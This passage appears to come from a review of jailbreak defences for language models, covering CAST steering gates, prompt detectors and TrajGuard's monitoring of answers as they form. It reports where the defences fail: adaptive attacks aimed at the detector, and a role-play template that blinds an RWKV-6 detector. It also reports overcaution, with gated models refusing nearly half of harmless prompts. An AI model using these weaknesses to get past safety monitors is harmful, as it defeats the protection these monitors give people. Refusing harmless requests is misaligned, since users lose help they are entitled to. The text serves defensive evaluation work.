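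Most of the answers behind CAST's 100% were repetitive text caused by the steering, which the automated judge counted as compliance. Only 7% to 11% of its answers to harmful prompts were coherent, so the 100% does not mean that CAST made the model more helpful to attackers. Bosco and Srinivasan also replaced CAST's cosine gate with their own detector, so the result is evidence about CAST's steering direction and not about how well its gate resists attack.

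The 12% refusal rate is also favourable, because the harmless prompts came from the same distribution as the detector's training data. On a harder set of harmless prompts, the detector fired on 21% and the gated model refused 46.3%. Simply returning a fixed refusal whenever the detector fired gave a refusal rate of 47.5% and about the same protection against attacks, so steering added no protection of its own.

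When attackers adapted their prompts to the defence, the results depended on the model. On Falcon-Mamba, the gate fired on all 100 altered prompts and 1% of attacks succeeded, compared with 15% without the defence. On a transformer, the success rate rose from 3.7% to 15.3% when the attack targeted the detector as well as the steering. Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that the detector limits the whole defence, because the model runs unmodified on any prompt that gets past it.

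A detector can fail even on familiar jailbreak templates if its training data lack them. On both transformers tested, detectors trained only on plain prompts fired on every harmless prompt placed inside a jailbreak template. Adding such prompts to the harmless training examples fixed this. On RWKV-6, another recurrent model, a well-known role-play template instead cut the detector's firing rate on harmful prompts from 100% to 0%.

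### Watching the answer as it forms

*TrajGuard* monitors the answer instead of the prompt. Its score is the Mahalanobis distance to a benign centroid minus the distance to a malicious one. If the score stays high for three steps, the system pauses and has the language model itself judge the text so far. Across 12 kinds of jailbreak, average attack success was 52–75% without a defence and 2–10% with *TrajGuard*, depending on the model.

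None of these attacks targeted the detector, so the figures don't show how it would perform against an attacker who knows about it, as the paper acknowledges. The distance score also depends on the judge to limit false alarms. On Vicuna 7B, the defence raised the false-positive rate by 1 percentage point with the judge and by 18.4 points without it. But the judge cannot catch attacks that the distance score misses, because it checks an answer only after the score has raised an alarm.
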